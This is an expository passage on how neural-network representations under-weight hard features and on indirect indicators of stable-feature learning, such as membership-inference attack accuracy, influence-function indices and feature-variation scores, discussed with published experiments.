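A search for the most prominent features inside a model may miss important ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two unrelated features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other bits was odd. The networks learned to output both without errors on new strings.

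The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the representation each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one only about 5%, although the network used both equally well.

This is possible because a later layer can amplify a weak signal. Suppose a and b are independent features with values of +1 or −1, and the representation is (3a, b). Then a accounts for 90% of the variance and b for 10%. A final layer that divides the first number by three gives both features the same influence on the output.

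Part of the difference arises because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the difference shrank but did not disappear. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's representation over more directions. Rare features took up less of the representation than common ones of equal difficulty.

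The bias does not always favour the simplest feature. In images of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. When the images contained three objects, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. An inspector therefore cannot correct for the bias with a fixed rule.

Several common methods inherit it:

- Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. With two components, one of the networks could still report the easy feature perfectly, but its reports of the hard feature were no better than guessing until it had at least four.
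- A sparse autoencoder tries to reproduce the representation. Leaving out a feature that explains 5% of the variance adds at most about 5% of the total variance to its error, so it has little incentive to give that feature an entry. Lampinen and colleagues warn that autoencoders may neglect important features for this reason.
- Comparisons of two models' representations can suggest that the models do the same thing when they do not. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature.

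Mean rank may suffer in the same way, because it depends on distances that the strongest features dominate.

The bias also affects what a model learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the model's learned representations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Retraining a final layer on unbalanced data could therefore make the model rely on a simple shortcut again, even if the representation contained everything needed to avoid it.

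Hermann and Lampinen found that a hard feature can also be missing from the model. In one experiment, a hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time and an easy one 80%. The network relied more on the easy one, and probes could read the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it. Nonlinear probes did little better. A probe can therefore fail because the model has not learned the feature. However, a feature that takes up little of the representation may still be essential to the model.

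### Changing a feature inside the model

To find out whether a model uses an encoded feature, a researcher can change the feature in the representation and see whether the output changes. Lampinen and colleagues did this for the bit strings. For each feature, they subtracted the average representation of strings without it from the average for strings with it, then added or subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector. Moving along the easy feature's vector reversed the network's answer about that feature on every string and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. The hard feature's vector worked the same way with a smaller change, and only an extremely large change along it also altered the answers about the easy feature. The network therefore used both directions, including the one that explained little of the variance.

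The experiment could isolate each feature because the two were unrelated in the data. In Waterbirds, birds and backgrounds are correlated, so the average difference vector between images with water and images with land would contain most of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds, just as the threshold rule would select detectors of both. Adding that vector could change the output of a model that used only the bird. With labels for birds and backgrounds, a researcher could avoid this by comparing landbirds on water with landbirds on land.

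The change can also produce a representation that no real image would produce, much as redrawing one feature of the slab data produced unfamiliar inputs. The model's response may then not reflect how it treats ordinary images. Intervening on one direction, like repainting a digit, tests only whether the model relies on what was changed.

A researcher can run the same experiment on an unlabelled feature using a dictionary entry or a neuron. If the output changes, the model uses the corresponding direction. The experiment doesn't show whether that direction represents the shape of a lesion, its size or the ruler beside it. To distinguish these, someone has to find or make images in which they vary separately.

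## Indirect indicators that need no knowledge of the features

A hospital checking whether a pneumonia detector has learned stable features may have no labels for those features, no matched pairs and no particular shortcut in mind. It may still have the training data, with class and domain labels, and perhaps a labelled sample from a new source. In a paper on privacy, Mahajan and colleagues proposed measuring how easily an attacker can tell which examples a model was trained on, which requires only these data. Two other papers from 2021 proposed measuring how much a model's behaviour differs across its training domains.

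### Guessing membership from the loss

Membership inference works because models tend to fit their training examples better than other examples. Mahajan and colleagues used one of the simplest versions:

1. Take a sample of training examples, called members, and an equal number of examples from the test domains, called non-members.
2. Compute the model's loss on each. With cross-entropy, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A p of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and a p of 0.14 gives a loss of about 2.
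3. Use the members' average loss as a threshold.
4. In a fresh sample of both kinds, call an example a member if its loss is below the threshold. The attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses, and guessing at random gives 50%.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20, and two models have the same losses on their training examples but different losses in a new domain.

| Examples | Losses | Correct guesses |
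|---|---|---|
| Members, both models | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 | 3 of 4 |
| Non-members, first model | 0.15, 0.60, 1.20, 2.00 | 3 of 4 |
| Non-members, second model | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 | 1 of 4 |

The attack accuracy is 75% for the first model and 50% for the second, whose losses are the same in both domains.

Mahajan and colleagues argue that a model that uses only stable features should resemble the second model. These features have the same relation to the label in every domain, so the model's losses should change little when the domain changes. If a model uses spurious features, its losses will change when those features change.

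The argument also assumes that the mix of objects stays the same. If a new hospital has more borderline cases of pneumonia, even a model that uses only the signs of disease will have higher losses there. Comparing representations across domains has the same problem.

### Why the attack and accuracy can disagree

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label gets the highest probability, whereas the attack depends on how high that probability is. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classifiers, A and B. The numbers below, for a two-class task, are invented to match their description.

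| | Probability of the correct label in training | Probability of the correct label in the new domain | Held-out accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on every example | 0.9 on 60% of examples, 0.2 on the rest | 60% | 70% |
| B | 0.9 on every example | 0.6 on every example | 100% | 100% |

B generalizes better than A and is also easier to attack. It classifies the new domain perfectly, but with less confidence than in training, so an attacker can identify every non-member from its loss. A misclassifies 40% of the examples, but its losses on the rest are similar to those of members.

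The example shows that the two measures can rank models differently, but not that the attack ranks them better. Model A may have learned a shortcut that fails on 40% of the new examples, while model B may have learned the right feature and only become less certain at an unfamiliar angle.

### Evidence from slabs and rotated digits

On the slab data, Mahajan and colleagues compared attack accuracy with the randomized AUC, which measures how little a model relies on the spurious linear feature. Models that relied less on it were harder to attack. This held under the large shift (p = 0.9) and the mild one (p = 0.2), where held-out accuracy was misleading.

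A calculation with two ideal models shows how the attack can succeed there. A model that uses only the linear feature is certain of the label outside the narrow uninformative strip and gives each label a probability of one half inside it. About 5% of the training examples lie in the strip, so the average training loss is 0.03, and the attacker calls every example in the strip a non-member.

| Feature used | Held-out accuracy, p = 0.2 | Attack accuracy, p = 0.2 | Held-out accuracy, p = 0.9 | Attack accuracy, p = 0.9 |
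|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 90% | 57.5% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Slab only | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Under the mild shift, the two models are equally accurate, but only the linear one is vulnerable to the attack. A simpler statistic, the generalization gap (training accuracy minus held-out accuracy), also separates them. It is 7.5 points for the linear model and zero for the slab model. In their supplement, Mahajan and colleagues report that the gap tracked stable features on these data, so the slab experiment gives no reason to prefer the attack to the gap.

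Both statistics also require the spurious relation to change between training and the held-out domain. If colour agrees with the label as often in the held-out domain as it does on average in training, a model that uses only colour has the same distribution of losses in both, and the attacker can do no better than chance.

The rotated images provide better evidence that the attack adds information beyond the gap between training and held-out accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues trained models with six methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images rotated to two, three and five angles. All the methods did about equally well on the training data, so higher held-out accuracy meant a smaller gap. Random-Match had higher held-out accuracy than IRM, but it had a worse mean rank and was easier to attack. Across both data sets, the methods fell in the same order on the attack as on mean rank, and Perfect-Match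 was best on both measures.

However, mean rank can also be poor because a network gives nearly the same output for all sevens, which Random-Match encourages. Such a network may also be easy to attack, since its training losses would be uniformly low and any higher loss would stand out. The two measures could therefore agree because both reflect this uniformity. Six methods, several of them closely related, are too few to rule that out.

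### Chest X-rays from three sources

Mahajan and colleagues introduced their chest X-ray data in the paper on matching, as a harder test than the digits. The images come from three collections, NIH, CheXpert and RSNA, and the task is to decide whether a patient has pneumonia. Each collection supplies 800 images for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing, half of them with pneumonia.

The researchers also added a spurious cue by shifting every image without pneumonia in the training sources downwards, by 45 for NIH, 35 for CheXpert and 15 for RSNA (presumably in pixels). They did not shift images in the held-out source. A network could therefore learn to associate lower lungs with the absence of pneumonia. A network that used only this cue would tend to diagnose pneumonia in every held-out image and score about 50%.

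They started from a pretrained network, trained it on two sources and tested it on the third. Perfect-Match needs the true pairs, which nobody knows, so they used MDGHybrid instead, which combines MatchDG's inferred pairs with altered copies of each image.

| Method | RSNA held out | CheXpert held out | NIH held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| IRM | 57.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
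| CSD | 58.6% | 64.4% | 54.7% |
| Random-Match | 56.3% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| MatchDG | 58.2% | 59.0% | 53.2% |
| MDGHybrid | 64.3% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| ERM trained on the test source itself | 73.8% | 66.5% | 59.9% |

With RSNA held out, ERM scored 79.8% and 81.8% on its two training sources but only 55.1% on RSNA. When ERM trained on CheXpert or NIH without the shift (last row), it reached only 66.5% and 59.9%. Much of its roughly 80% accuracy on the shifted images therefore probably came from the position of the lungs, although the model trained on two sources also had more data.

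MDGHybrid scored 64.3% on RSNA, about halfway between ERM and a model trained on RSNA itself. Its altered copies included random crops, which move the lungs within the frame, so its training may have directly discouraged the use of position. But it did no better than ERM on CheXpert, where CSD and IRM did best. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that variation among the images in the training sources may explain the mixed results.

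Mahajan and colleagues then attacked the models in their paper on privacy. With RSNA or NIH held out, attack accuracy tracked the generalization gap, and on RSNA MDGHybrid was the hardest to attack, followed by MatchDG. With CheXpert held out, CSD had a larger gap than MatchDG but was about equally hard to attack. They speculate that CSD resisted the attack because it had learned stable features.

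The experiment could not confirm this because it included no direct measure of stable features for these data. On the digits, they could compare the attack with mean rank. They write that they are therefore "unable to conclude" whether methods that learn more stable features are harder to attack on these data. Using the attack as evidence that CSD had learned stable features would assume the relation they wanted to test.

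Another attack gives a less favourable picture of CSD. An attacker who saw only a model's output probabilities tried to identify which of three sources an X-ray came from, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The attacker succeeded 67.8% of the time against CSD, more often than against any other method, compared with 61.8% for ERM and 57.1% for MDGHybrid. This does not prove that CSD relied on spurious features, because the signs of disease can also differ between hospitals, but the results of the two attacks conflict.

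The researchers had added the shift themselves, so they could have tested whether a model relied on it by moving the same X-ray up and down. That would have been more direct than either attack, though it would not have shown whether the model had learned the signs of pneumonia.

### Memorization without a change of domain

Membership inference can also succeed because the model has memorized individual members (its training examples), for example by learning that one particular blurred image is a seven. Most research on membership inference draws members and non-members from the same population to measure this effect. Mahajan and colleagues drew their non-members from other domains, so a high attack accuracy in their results could come from memorization, the change of domain, or both.

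Their experiment with differential privacy suggests that memorization affects attack accuracy. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much any single example can affect the model. On rotated MNIST, ERM was much harder to attack with the noise than without it, at every noise level they tried. But nothing about the noise favours shape over features that fail at new angles, so attack accuracy can fall because of a training change that was not designed to make features more stable.

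Later research found a link between spurious features and membership risk, but it does not clearly support the proposal. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. With one of their random-noise patterns, one to three such images among at least 50,000 were enough for a network to associate the pattern with the class. The altered images were also easier to identify as members of the training set. This is consistent with the idea that relying on a spurious feature exposes training data, but a pattern that appears in only three images is also close to a memorized detail.

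*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) tested whether reducing a model's reliance on a spurious feature makes it harder to attack. It used LiRA, a stronger attack. For each example, the attacker trains some models with the example and some without it, then checks which group the target model's confidence on that example resembles more. Members and non-members come from the same data set.

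The experiment compared ERM with group DRO, which reduces the worst group's loss, and with last-layer retraining. The table shows the share of members the attacker identified while misclassifying 0.1% of non-members (about 3% for Waterbirds) as members. The spurious group is one in which the usual correlation fails, such as waterbirds on land.

| Data set | Other group, ERM | Spurious group, ERM | Spurious group, group DRO | Spurious group, last layer retrained |
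|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.1% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| MultiNLI | 5.9% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CivilComments | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Both methods improved worst-group accuracy on these data sets, but the attack succeeded about as often as before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorization, which neither method reduced. On Waterbirds, a network whose general rule misclassifies waterbirds on land can still fit the few in its training set by memorizing them.

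The result does not directly refute Mahajan and colleagues, because their attack includes a change of domain. ERM and group DRO also learned very similar representations, so arguably the features stayed the same and only the final layer's use of them changed. If so, the attack would miss a large change in which features the model uses.

The attack's success also depends on the number of classes. When Zhang and colleagues merged the 62 classes of a satellite-image data set into four, the attack became less successful on average. A developer can therefore use attack accuracy at most to compare models trained for the same task on the same data.

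### How each domain would change the final layer

The attack on the X-rays needed labelled images from the held-out source. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, proposed an index that needs only the training domains. It measures how the final part of the model would change if one domain counted slightly more in training. If the model uses features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, giving more weight to any domain should change the model in the same direction. If it uses colour, giving more weight to a domain in which colour is more reliable will make the model rely more on colour.

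To compute the index, they keep the representation fixed and consider only the parameters γ of the final part. The influence of domain e is

I_e = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_e,

where ∇ℓ_e is the gradient of that domain's loss with respect to γ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The index is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of I_e across domains. A lower index means that the domains pull more nearly alike.

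For example, in the coloured digits, let the label y and the colour c each be +1 or −1, and let the model predict y as γc with squared error. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, so the average of yc is 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, and the best γ for the pooled data is 0.7. The influences are +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. If the model uses shape instead, the corresponding average is 0.5 in both domains, so both influences and their variance are zero.

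The index has no natural scale, so Ye and colleagues also compute it after shuffling all the examples into artificial domains. If the real index is much higher than the shuffled one, the model has probably learned features that vary across the training domains. A low index suggests stable features only if the model is also accurate, since a model that ignores its input could have a low index too.

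In experiments on Colored MNIST that varied the strength of IRM and of a related method, REx, a lower index was associated with higher accuracy in the worst domain, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.98.

The test on the VLCS photographs was less demanding. With one source held out, the real and shuffled indices were nearly equal for ERM and for Mixup, which trains on blends of examples. For group DRO, the real index was higher. Ye and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that group DRO would do worse on the held-out photographs.

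| Method | Accuracy on unused images from the training sources | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 84.2% | 63.9% |
| ERM | 83.3% | 62.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.7% | 60.2% |

Accuracy on the training sources would have led to the same prediction. ERM also lost about 20 points on the new source, although its index did not indicate that it had learned varying features.

Ye and colleagues assume that features that are stable across the training domains will remain stable elsewhere. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, the colour model's index would have been as low as the shape model's. They consider it unrealistic to expect a model to avoid such a feature. When ERM's real and shuffled indices match, they advise developers who want better results to collect more domains.

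### How much the learned features vary

The other proposal measures the learned features themselves. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define two quantities for each number φ in a representation:

- Its variation is the largest difference between its distributions in any two domains, comparing only examples of the same class.
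- Its informativeness is how much its distributions differ between classes. For each pair of classes, they take the domain in which the difference is smallest, then average over the pairs.

Features with low variation in training are useful only if they also vary little in new domains. Ye and colleagues express this condition with an expansion function s. If an informative feature has variation v across the training domains, its variation across all domains must be at most s(v). The function must approach zero as v does, so an informative feature that does not vary in training cannot vary in any domain. They call the problem learnable if such a function exists. They prove that, for a linear final layer, the increase in loss from the worst training domain to the worst domain overall is at most a constant times s(v), where v is now the largest variation of any combination of the features.

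The assumption fails if every training image of a 0 has a red background and every 1 a blue one, while new domains reverse the colours. Each digit's background colour is then constant in training but varies a great deal afterwards. The assumption also fails in the matching paper's numerical example, where a developer who preferred low variation would choose x₁ over the true stable feature, x₁ − x₂.

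For choosing among trained models, Ye and colleagues use the score

accuracy − r × variation,

where accuracy comes from unused images in the training domains, variation is the average over the features, and r sets the exchange rate. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.90 and a variation of 0.30, and another has 0.88 and 0.10. With r = 0.2, their scores are 0.84 and 0.86, so the rule selects the less accurate model. In practice they set r to the standard deviation of accuracy divided by that of variation, among models within ten points of the best.

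They trained 200 models for each choice of held-out domain, using ERM and four other methods.

| Data set | Held-out accuracy, selected by accuracy alone | Held-out accuracy, selected by the score |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| Office-Home | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| VLCS | 75.7% | 76.3% |

The score led to a better choice in nine of the 12 cases, an equally good choice in two and a worse choice in one. The gains are modest, but the rule needs no new data or further training.

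Ye and colleagues also checked the assumption on Office-Home, using about two million features from thousands of models. Some uninformative features hardly varied across the training domains but varied widely across all the domains, so no expansion function could cover every feature. Among features with informativeness above 0.15, a suitable function existed. But they needed data from the held-out domains to draw it, and a developer choosing a model for a new hospital would not have such data.
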